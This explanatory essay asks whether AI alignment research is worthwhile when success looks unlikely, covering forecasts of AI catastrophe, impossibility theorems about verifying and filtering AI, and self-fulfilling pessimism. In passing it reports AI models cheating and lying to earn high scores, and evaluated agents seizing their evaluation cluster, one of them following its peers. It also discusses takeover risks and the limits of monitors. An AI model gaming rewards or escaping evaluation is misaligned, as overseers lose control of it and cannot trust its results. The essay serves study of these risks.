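# Is AI alignment research worth doing when success looks unlikely or impossible?

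## What people are estimating when they give odds on alignment

AI alignment is the effort to get artificial intelligence systems to act as their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people instructing them. This is difficult because developers train a model on large amounts of data and then reward it for outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a model can learn to score well without learning to do what its developers wanted. Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures, that current models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. (Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.) One of his examples is the Hugging Face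 hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

Most of the worry concerns systems that do not exist yet. Advanced AI means AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. An aligned superintelligence "actually does what we ask the way we mean it" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss on that scale, such as a future in which people never again have a say in what happens to them. Bensinger and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic groups in the field, and expect extinction if anyone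 builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods.

People in the field often combine all this into one number, their "p(doom)", which is their personal probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people using AI to build biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. Only part of that has to do with alignment. The risk that someone uses a perfectly obedient AI to cause a plague adds to p(doom), and a worldwide decision never to build superintelligence would lower p(doom) without aligning any AI. So a p(doom) of 10% doesn't mean a 90% chance that alignment succeeds.

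### Three probabilities

Someone who calls alignment hopeless could be making a claim about any of three quantities:

- The *chance of solvability* is the probability that people could achieve alignment at all, given enough work.
- The *chance of success* is the probability that they do achieve it, and use it, before an unaligned system does irreversible harm.
- The *chance of making a difference* is the probability that one person's or project's work turns failure into success.

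One person can consistently give very different odds on whether alignment is solvable, whether it will succeed, and whether a given project will make the difference. In a made-up example, a funder is 90% sure that alignment can be solved eventually, perhaps after a century of work. If it can, she gives researchers a 20% chance of finding the solution before somebody builds a system that needs it. If they find it in time, she gives a 50% chance that the leading developers adopt it, since it may be slow or expensive to run. Her overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%. She then judges that funding a particular research project would raise the 20% to 20.1%, which would raise the chance of success from 9% to 9.045%. The project therefore has a 0.045% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 2,200.

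(The subtraction assumes that the project can only help. If it might also turn a success into a failure, the gap is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming.)

A low chance that alignment is solvable limits both the chance of success and the chance of making a difference, because nobody can succeed at an impossible task or change its outcome. Both can still be low even if alignment is probably solvable. The chance of making a difference can also be small when the outlook is good, because things would have gone well anyway. *Success without dignity* disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, and argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and produces no surprising insights. If so, part of the chance of success does not depend on extra work, and a new researcher cannot credit that part to her own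 effort.

The separation matters because people can give the same odds of success for different reasons. One person might think the problem has no solution, while another thinks the solution will arrive twenty years too late. Delaying AI development would improve the odds only if the second person is right. A third person may be fairly hopeful about the field but doubt that one more career could matter. Her worry is whether it is reasonable to act on a tiny chance of affecting an enormous stake, a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

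### What counts as success

Forecasters also differ on what they count as success. The strictest standard is a proof that a given system is safe, and formal impossibility results apply most directly to this standard.

Engineers in other fields settle for an acceptably low risk, and many people in AI do the same, though they disagree about how low. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira interviews Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur whose p(doom) is 10%. Kaplan hopes to bring it under 1% by giving millions of people personal AI systems, and then under 0.01% with networks of AIs that check one another's work. Cutting the risk of extinction to 0.5% would still leave it fifty times as high as his final target, though many people would call that a success. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, probably would not. Fortune quotes him arguing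 that extinction is bad enough for even a 1% chance to matter.

A looser view treats alignment as maintenance. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) calls it "a process, not an endpoint". Hanania compares the alarming safety tests of 2026 to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, and he expects the dangers of a new technology to appear early. On this view, success means that people keep finding and repairing faults in time. Christiano's view implies that there may be one fault nobody can repair. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

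Estimating the odds of success in an endless process also requires choosing a time span. Suppose each generation of AI models has a 99% chance of passing without irreversible harm, independently of the others. The chance of getting through ten generations is then about 90% (0.99^10), and the chance of getting through a hundred is about 37%. Unless the risk per generation keeps falling, one person may be optimistic about the next decade and another pessimistic about the next century even though they agree on the risk per generation.

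So one careful person could, again with invented numbers, give a 2% chance to a proof of safety, 40% to a risk below one in a thousand, and 75% to ten more years of successful repairs without contradicting herself. If someone asked her for "the odds on alignment", she could honestly give any of the three.

### The estimates of late 2026

The most widely quoted figure of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. On 8 September his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added in the same post that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence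 and is not clearly on track to get one. He was referring to future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low".

Two months later Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety group Redwood Research, published a higher number over a much shorter period. He was responding to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They also say that companies are not on track to align it. In a post on X, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Shlegeris wrote of "a very real possibility (maybe 20%) that within a year" misalignment will "prevent you from going about life normally". The reasons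 he lists include death, enslavement and collateral damage such as the release of bioweapons or the outbreak of major wars.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes the sentence to Christiano, apparently by mistake. The New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says* credits the warning to Shlegeris, as does Wennerberg.

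Christiano had given several numbers of his own that month:

- He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- On the current trajectory he sees a 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, as Patel summarises the interview.
- If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip" on takeover, with no date attached.
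- He thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

These estimates are compatible. If a takeover next year would require the kind of system Patel describes, a 10% chance of takeover and a 1 in 3 chance of that system imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover if the system exists. Only the last estimate on the list is directly about whether alignment works, and it covers each method separately, so the chance that some method or combination succeeds could be higher.

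Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investor, is at the other end of the range. Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* records Narayanan's p(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero", even though he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He argues that many competing parties, each of whom has to pay for its data centres, will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) gives no number but is similarly optimistic, arguing that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it didn't, other AIs on the human side could fight back. Neither argument justifies an estimate anywhere near zero, because competition among AIs might leave humans out rather than restrain every AI, and intelligence does not obviously bring goodwill.

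An older study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts also produced a low estimate, though a less absolute one. According to The Irish Times, the study put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1%. In 2023, a separate group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she takes the range of estimates mainly as a sign that nobody knows.

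### Why the numbers do not line up

Some of the spread in these odds is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people forecasting different things. Shlegeris's 20% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" don't show that Shlegeris is twice as worried. Hubinger's event is the death of all humans, while a large war set off by AI misalignment would satisfy Shlegeris's wording even if most of humanity survived. Spreading Hubinger's figure evenly over his decade gives about 1% a year, but this doesn't make Shlegeris twenty times as worried, because no one in this debate expects the risk to be the same every year. Hubinger's figure is also only a lower bound, so his own estimate could be 12% or 60%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains about this habit of publishing only a lower bound, which the commenter thinks makes people in the field sound less worried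 than they are.

An AI takeover also wouldn't necessarily mean extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that keeping humans alive would probably slow the industrial expansion of an AI in full control by less than a month, so even a weak motive to spare people might be enough. "Loss of control" is even vaguer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. People also mean different things by "doom". Narayanan, who puts the probability of doom at zero, gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, which many people would consider doom.

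Reporters sometimes change the period a forecast covers as well. The Irish Times gave the "more than 10 per cent" forecast a deadline of 2030, apparently merging Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade", which runs to 2036.

A more basic problem for anyone deciding about research is that people can agree on the event, the date and the odds while disagreeing about whether alignment will work. Leaving misuse aside, suppose Ana and Ben both put extinction from AI within ten years at 10.8%, and both think an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone with probability 60%. Ana gives 90% to superintelligence arriving in that time and 20% to alignment failing if it does (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108). Ben gives 20% to its arrival and 90% to alignment failing if it does (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108). Ana thinks alignment will probably work, while Ben thinks it will almost certainly fail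 but doubts superintelligence will arrive within ten years. They would probably give a young researcher opposite advice, despite having the same p(doom).

A person choosing a career, or a funder with a budget, can put effort into alignment research, into stopping or slowing the construction of advanced AI, as Lifland and colleagues urge, or into something else altogether. To choose among these, she needs to estimate how much difference her effort would make under each option. A p(doom), whether her own or Hubinger's, is not an estimate of that.

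## What the impossibility arguments prove

Several authors claim to have shown that alignment is impossible, some with theorems and some with informal reasoning. The strongest version of the claim is that no amount of work could produce aligned advanced AI, and a weaker version is that none could *guarantee* that an advanced AI is aligned. The theorems mostly support the weaker version, and usually only for a method of checking that must work on every possible system.

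### From the halting problem to "will this program cause harm?"

The best-known argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a superintelligent machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. They ask whether anyone could write a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will hurt people. Anyone with such a checker could contain the machine simply by blocking the program if the answer is yes and running it if the answer is no.

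The impossibility arguments prove that the checker can't exist, using a result Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program, uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When the contrary program runs on its own code, it stops exactly when the algorithm predicts that it won't. So any such algorithm gets at least one case wrong.

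Alfonseca and colleagues then reduce the halting problem to the question about harm, meaning that they show how an answer to the harm question would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and suppose that someone wants to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, so that this part can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that does hurt people.
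3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful routine only if T halts, so HaltHarm hurts people if and only if T halts on I.
4. Run the supposed checker on HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T halts and a "no" means that T runs forever. The checker has solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

For example, suppose T goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. HaltHarm is then dangerous exactly when the conjecture is false. So a perfect harm checker would settle the conjecture by reading the program's dozen lines of code.

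The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program. A checker could still work for some of them, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes about the halting problem itself. An engineer could also write one particular program and prove that it is harmless. The proof even relies on a harmless general-purpose computer: in step 2, T can be any computation whatsoever, and it hurts nobody because it has no contact with the world. (An AI with no contact with the world would be useless too, so this says little about useful ones.)

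People sometimes settle hard cases of an undecidable question. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used "busy beavers" to show how difficult containment would be in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a preprint of the same paper. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016 the record five-state program ran for 47,176,870 steps, but mathematicians couldn't prove that about 40 other programs would never halt, though they believed so. In 2024 an online collaboration confirmed the record by working through the remaining cases without a general method.

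Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate answers are possible, with at best an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. These errors don't have to be dangerous. If a checker blocks every program that it fails to prove safe, its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs.

They also consider the reply that designers could build only programs simple enough to verify, as engineers already do for train scheduling. They reject it because a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not support.

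Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the same mathematics but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. But instead of starting with an arbitrary model, designers can start with a few components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, which yields an endless supply of aligned systems.

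Melo and colleagues' simplest example is halting. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each layer, so a finite stack of layers always halts. Whether such a network is aligned is then decidable, because a checker could try all 2^L possible inputs of L bits. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that is roughly 10^301 inputs, which is far too many to check. It takes far less computation to attach a "judge" program that inspects each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default, so that the combined system always satisfies the judge. They assume that someone can write a judge that recognises misaligned outputs, and they admit that defining it is the main difficulty. If they are right, undecidability does not prevent people from building an aligned system, and the hard part is stating what people want precisely enough for a program to check.

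### Verifying and filtering systems of finite size

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Arguments from computational complexity fill this gap by showing that a question can have an answer that takes far too long to compute.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, lists three things people would want from a procedure that certifies AI systems as aligned. It should be *sound*, so that it never certifies a misaligned system. It should be *complete*, so that it never rejects an aligned one. And it should be *tractable*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three, although any two are possible:

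- Without tractability, exact solvers can fully check small networks, in a time that may grow exponentially.
- Without completeness, a fast verifier can certify a system's behaviour on a limited range of inputs and certify nothing outside it.
- Without soundness, developers can score a system on tests. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluation in this category, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

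One reason for the trilemma is that checking even simple properties of standard neural networks is NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Agarwal's other reason, a statistical one, is that a fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems might agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester whose inputs all miss that gap can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

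The statistical argument is weaker than Agarwal suggests, because it applies only to a tester who watches outputs. Someone who can inspect the system's internals can read the value of θ directly. Agarwal's example of a real guarantee is a sorting algorithm, which mathematicians can prove correct for every possible list without testing any. Likewise, in Agarwal's experiment, a verification method used the internal weights of a small trained network to certify its output across up to 49% of the target region, which contains infinitely many inputs. On larger parts of the region, the method returned "inconclusive". Agarwal takes this as the predicted gap, but the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule in some of the uncertified region.

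This objection does not refute the argument from NP-completeness. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the trilemma to finite hardware, using the example of chess, where nobody has computed perfect play even though the board has only 64 squares. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, similarly argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete. For problems of this type, one harmful input proves a system unsafe, and anyone can check it quickly, but there is no known way to always give a short proof that no harmful input exists.

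Yao adds four further claims of impossibility:

- Safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems.
- Rare disasters can't supply enough training examples.
- Safety rules contain more information than a feasible network can store.
- Training for capability works against safety.

The claim about volume is probably the least worrying, though it sounds the most final. Whole numbers take up zero length on the number line, but people can easily pick one because they don't pick at random. Training doesn't pick systems at random either. For the claim to count against alignment, Yao would need to show that no feasible training method can be aimed at the safe set.

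A developer who can't verify a model before releasing it might still filter its inputs and outputs, but a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues, *On the impossibility of separating intelligence from judgment*, claims that filtering has limits too. According to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Ball and colleagues construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and they identify settings in which filtering outputs is also computationally intractable. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe a cryptographic mechanism in which a powerful model with access to hidden structure, such as a secret key, can recover a harmful meaning that a smaller, faster filter can't detect.

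Dutt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they put filters around several existing models and gave the filters more and more computation. The rate of harmful outputs fell each time and then levelled off above zero. They argue that this is expected because common alignment methods make harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. But a rate above zero could be anything from one output in ten to one in a trillion. Dutt and colleagues also counted harmful outputs with a keyword rule, so some of the remaining outputs they counted could be harmless text that contains the wrong words.

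### Conflicting values and the long-run needs of machines

Some arguments would apply even if verification were easy. One is that human values conflict, so there is nothing coherent to align an AI with. According to Großmann, a 2018 paper by Peter Eckersley uses impossibility results from social choice theory to conclude that no single objective can satisfy all reasonable requirements. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The classic illustration of the difficulty has three voters and three options. The first voter ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule never settles on a winner.

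Großmann goes further and argues that the values AI is meant to align with change over time, and that widespread use of AI may itself change them. A system could therefore gradually come to comply with people's values by changing what they want. He also thinks harmful outcomes are poor evidence of misalignment, because people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards.

These are real problems for anyone who wants an AI to act for humanity as a whole. They show much less about whether an AI can do what a particular user or developer intends. Parliaments and courts face the same conflicts of value and never satisfy everyone. An AI that let people argue about their values at their own pace would still be a great improvement on one that overrode them.

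The systems theorist Forrest Landry has a more unusual argument, which Remmelt Ellen has written up for readers in AI safety. Landry argues that if machinery can maintain and replace its own parts without human help, parts that happen to create the conditions for their own survival and reproduction will become more common, whether or not anything intends this. Machines need different conditions from people. Making a silicon chip, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400°C. To correct for this, a control system would have to sense the machinery's effects on the world, model them and act on them, but it can track only a small fraction of them. The effects it misses accumulate, shifting conditions towards those the machines need until humans can no longer live on the planet. Landry expects this to take less than 500 years.

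Critics reply that machines don't have to take over the environment to get what they need. Chip factories already melt silicon without heating the town outside, and much of what machines need is available elsewhere in the solar system. A superintelligence that cared about people might also notice the drift and prevent it. Ellen answers that temperature is only the easiest condition to control, and that an error-correcting system would itself favour the harmful variants it couldn't detect. The disagreement is therefore about whether correction can keep up with selection. It might, because evolution needs variation and digital systems can copy themselves far more exactly than animals can. Landry's argument makes drift a plausible danger but doesn't show that it is inevitable. And if he is right about the timescale, alignment that holds for a few centuries could still be very valuable.

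Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long collected such arguments, makes a more general case. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he surveys proposals for confining AI in an isolated environment and concludes that they are unlikely to work. He also puts the burden of proof on the optimists, since nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control advanced AI. He is right that there is no proof, and it would be unwise to treat alignment as known to be possible. But many engineering projects begin without a proof that they can succeed, so the lack of one leaves the chance that alignment is solvable uncertain rather than low.

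### Four tests for an impossibility argument

Four questions are useful for working out how much any of these arguments should lower somebody's estimate of the chance of solvability:

- What does "aligned" mean in the argument?
- Does the argument cover all systems, or only some?
- Does it deny a guarantee, or does it deny an acceptable level of risk?
- Do its assumptions fit systems that people might actually build?

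*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) claims to prove that every useful neural network has "catastrophic" failures almost everywhere, but it defines a catastrophe as a point where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. An aligned system needs many such points. For example, a bank's AI system must treat "transfer the money" and "don't transfer the money" very differently, though the two strings are nearly the same. Sharp changes in the wrong places are a weakness, as when imperceptible alterations to an image change how a classifier labels it. But even if Yao's proofs hold up, and several are only sketches, they don't show that useful systems must act against their users' intentions.

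According to Großmann, Ball and colleagues construct models that defeat every efficient filter. This means that no such filter can be guaranteed to work on every model, but it doesn't mean that all models defeat these filters or that ordinary training would produce one that does. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, which he says works "only for arbitrary programs".

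Defenders of the computability argument reply that a superintelligence would be a single program able to carry out any computation the world presents to it, so the undecidability would apply to that one system. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such a program, and also assume that its language includes an operation that harms people. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. However, a system can be unpredictable in some respects and predictable in the ones that matter. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can still be sure that it won't send an email if it has no network connection. The undecidability threatens people only if the system will carry out the harmful operation whenever some calculation comes out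 a certain way, and alignment research aims to build a system that won't.

**Guarantee or acceptable risk.** *The Alignment Trap* counts an agent as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Yao recognises that engineers accept some risk, and argues that the acceptable amount shrinks towards zero as AI grows more capable. The argument uses a standard rule from risk analysis, on which the tolerable frequency F of an accident falls as its death toll N rises, so that F × N^α stays below a constant, with α at least 1. Suppose that α is 1 and society tolerates an accident that kills 100 people once a century. It would then tolerate one that kills all eight billion people once in eight billion years. That is an extraordinarily strict standard, but it isn't zero. Yao gets to zero by letting the potential damage grow without limit, whereas the number of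 people alive is finite. (Counting future generations would make the standard stricter still.)

Großmann's better reply to those who would settle for an acceptable risk is that rare failures add up. Suppose people use an AI system a billion times a day, and each use has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is then about 31%. Reducing that to one in a thousand would require a failure rate below 3 in 10^15 per use. Testing can't confirm a rate that low, because being 95% confident that a rate is below a small number p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, or roughly 3,000 years of use at a billion a day. Großmann adds that one failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that get results at the expense of alignment.

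This makes "good enough" a much more demanding standard than it sounds, but not an impossible one. The calculation assumes that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If three independent safeguards would all have to fail at once, and each fails one time in 100,000, the combined rate is 1 in 10^15, which meets the standard. Making them independent is difficult, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs and can influence each other. In the Hugging Face hack, one agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on partly because its peers were doing it, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Großmann quotes.

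The undecidability result applies only to systems that can simulate any computation with unlimited memory. Agarwal notes that deployed language models don't qualify, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision. Only the NP-hardness result applies to those models. An AI agent that can write files and run code comes closer to meeting that condition, although its memory is still finite.

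Finiteness also helps less than it seems to because, as Melo and colleagues point out, checking one finite computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, which would then need checking itself. This makes the complexity results more relevant to real systems, but they describe worst cases. As Großmann acknowledges, they don't imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify. He defends using them by arguing that a *general* guarantee must also hold in the worst case. That is true, but a developer needs an argument about one system that it designed itself, preferably with verification in mind.

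None of the arguments here passes all four tests. Together, they are strong evidence that no fast procedure can certify every AI system without error, and fairly strong evidence that testing alone cannot establish safety. They are much weaker evidence that people cannot deliberately build one aligned system at a level of risk they would accept.

### What a sound proof would be good for

The existing theorems already help funders judge research proposals. A funder can turn down anyone who promises a quick, infallible test for any model, much as patent offices turn down perpetual-motion machines. Agarwal describes the trilemma as a map because it shows which property researchers have to give up and what they can still work on, such as verifying behaviour over a limited range of inputs, measuring the uncertainty in test results, or learning to read a model's goals from its internals. Melo and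 colleagues would have developers design systems from the start so that the proof is possible. The related Guaranteed Safe AI programme combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees are only as good as the model of the world. This is a serious limitation in an open environment, but researchers can work on it.

A proof of the stronger claim, that nobody could build aligned superintelligence at any acceptable level of risk, would matter much more. In a statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it wants to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. If alignment were provably impossible, that condition could never be met, and the case for a temporary halt would become a case for a permanent ban. Governments that now treat the danger as one opinion among several could have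 their own mathematicians check the proof. Money for making superintelligence safe would be better spent on preventing its construction, or on keeping AI systems below the level at which the proof applies.

A proof that only rules out guarantees has less dramatic consequences. Yao ends *The Alignment Trap* with a choice between limiting what AI can do, accepting a risk that nobody can verify, and inventing safety methods that don't rely on verification. Each leaves work for safety researchers, because even limiting capabilities requires knowing where to set the limit. Großmann wants to put resources into making institutions more resilient now, rather than wait for a solution that may never arrive. He also says alignment research has value, since much of it shows how models fail.

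One proposal is to offer a prize for a proof that alignment is impossible, because nearly all the field's funding goes to work that assumes a solution exists. Ellen has suggested spending a few million dollars on investigating the opposite assumption. The rules would be hard to write. If they required only a proof that "alignment is impossible", Alfonseca and colleagues could claim the prize for a theorem that has changed few people's plans. The four tests suggest better rules. The organisers would have to define alignment, require the result to cover every design that developers could realistically use, set a level of risk (one chance in a thousand per century, say), and require assumptions that others can check against real hardware.

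Perhaps nobody would ever win under those rules, and an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that alignment is possible, because an impossibility claim can be true but too vague or too difficult to prove. Failed entries could still be worth paying for. When an impossibility proof fails, it usually fails at a particular assumption, and designers can learn from this which kind of system the proof doesn't cover. Melo and colleagues arrived at their constructive proposal this way, by noticing that the undecidability result depends on the word "arbitrary".

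## How a belief about the odds can change the odds

The chance that alignment research succeeds depends partly on how many people work on it, unlike a proof in computability theory, which holds whatever people think of it. People who think the work is hopeless may never start, so a low estimate could help cause failure if enough people share it.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton's example is the Last National Bank, an imaginary bank that is doing well in 1932. Like any bank, it doesn't keep enough cash to repay every depositor at once. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent.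 Predictions about nature don't have this effect, and Merton notes that astronomers' forecasts don't change the orbit of Halley's comet.

Merton also warned that the person who started the rumour can later point to the closed bank as proof that he was right. If pessimism emptied the field of alignment research, people who had called the problem impossible could likewise point out that nobody had solved it.

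Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews the statistical studies and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent American banks. In the panic of 1893, runs seem to have forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, though they later reopened. But in the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed had already been in worse shape than those that survived. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the people in the queue, and their confidence could keep a solvent bank from failing. Whether pessimism is self-fulfilling therefore depends on how strongly people respond to it and how much their response changes the outcome.

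### Forecasts that match the world they produce

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave machine learning a mathematical version of the idea. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of their examples, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. The bank's estimate of her risk of default is now too low for the loan it offers. The bank could retrain its model on the new defaults, but the new model would lead to new interest rates, which would change the defaults again. The process settles only when the predictions fit the outcomes they bring about, a state called performative stability. The paper shows that retraining reliably reaches this state under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model changes people's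 behavior only slightly.

The same idea applies to a single probability. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it matches the actual probability of the event after people have heard the forecast and acted on it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their assumptions about how the forecast affects the actual chance, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper published 30%, the actual chance would be about 25%. But either 10% or 90% would be accurate if published about the same bank on the same morning.

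### A model of belief and effort

A similar model for alignment, with invented numbers, has only three quantities. Let c be the generally believed chance of success, e the share of potential researchers who join the field, and s the resulting chance of success.

- e = c/0.2, up to a maximum of 1. Nobody joins if success looks impossible, and everyone who might join does so once the believed chance reaches 20%.
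- s = 0.01 + 0.29e². The chance is 1% if nobody joins and 30% if everybody does.

Squaring e means that each researcher is more useful when there are more of them, since they check one another's work and train newcomers. The first half of the possible researchers would raise the chance of success from 1% to only about 8%, and the second half would raise it to 30%.

A belief is self-consistent when s equals c. When c is below 20%, this requires c = 0.01 + 7.25c², which has solutions of about 1.1% and 12.7%. When c is 20% or higher, everyone has joined and s is 30%, so a belief of 30% is also self-consistent.

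The middle belief, 12.7%, is unstable. Suppose people start by believing the chance of success is 12%, see how many researchers join, revise their belief to the chance that number implies, and repeat. Their belief falls to 11.4%, then 10.5%, 9.0% and 6.8%, and ends up at 1.1%. If they start at 14%, it rises to 15.2%, 17.8% and 23.9%, and then to 30%. Small errors grow near 12.7% because a one-point change in belief changes the actual chance by about 1.8 points, but they shrink near 1.1%, where the same change moves the actual chance by less than 0.2 points.

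One forecaster could therefore say 1.1% and another 30%, and each would be right if people believed her. The two forecasters might agree about how hard alignment is and how much researchers can achieve, and disagree only about what other people will do.

The shared belief is the one that matters here. One person's private doubts barely change c, although they may change whether she joins. A famous researcher's public estimate could have a larger effect.

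People can keep up an optimistic belief of this kind while knowing that it affects the outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan around it, each expecting to fall behind if it missed the schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Biggs uses the term more narrowly, for cases where at least some of the people involved don't realise their belief is causing the outcome. But alignment researchers could believe in a 30% chance of success while knowing that it depends on their staying in the field.

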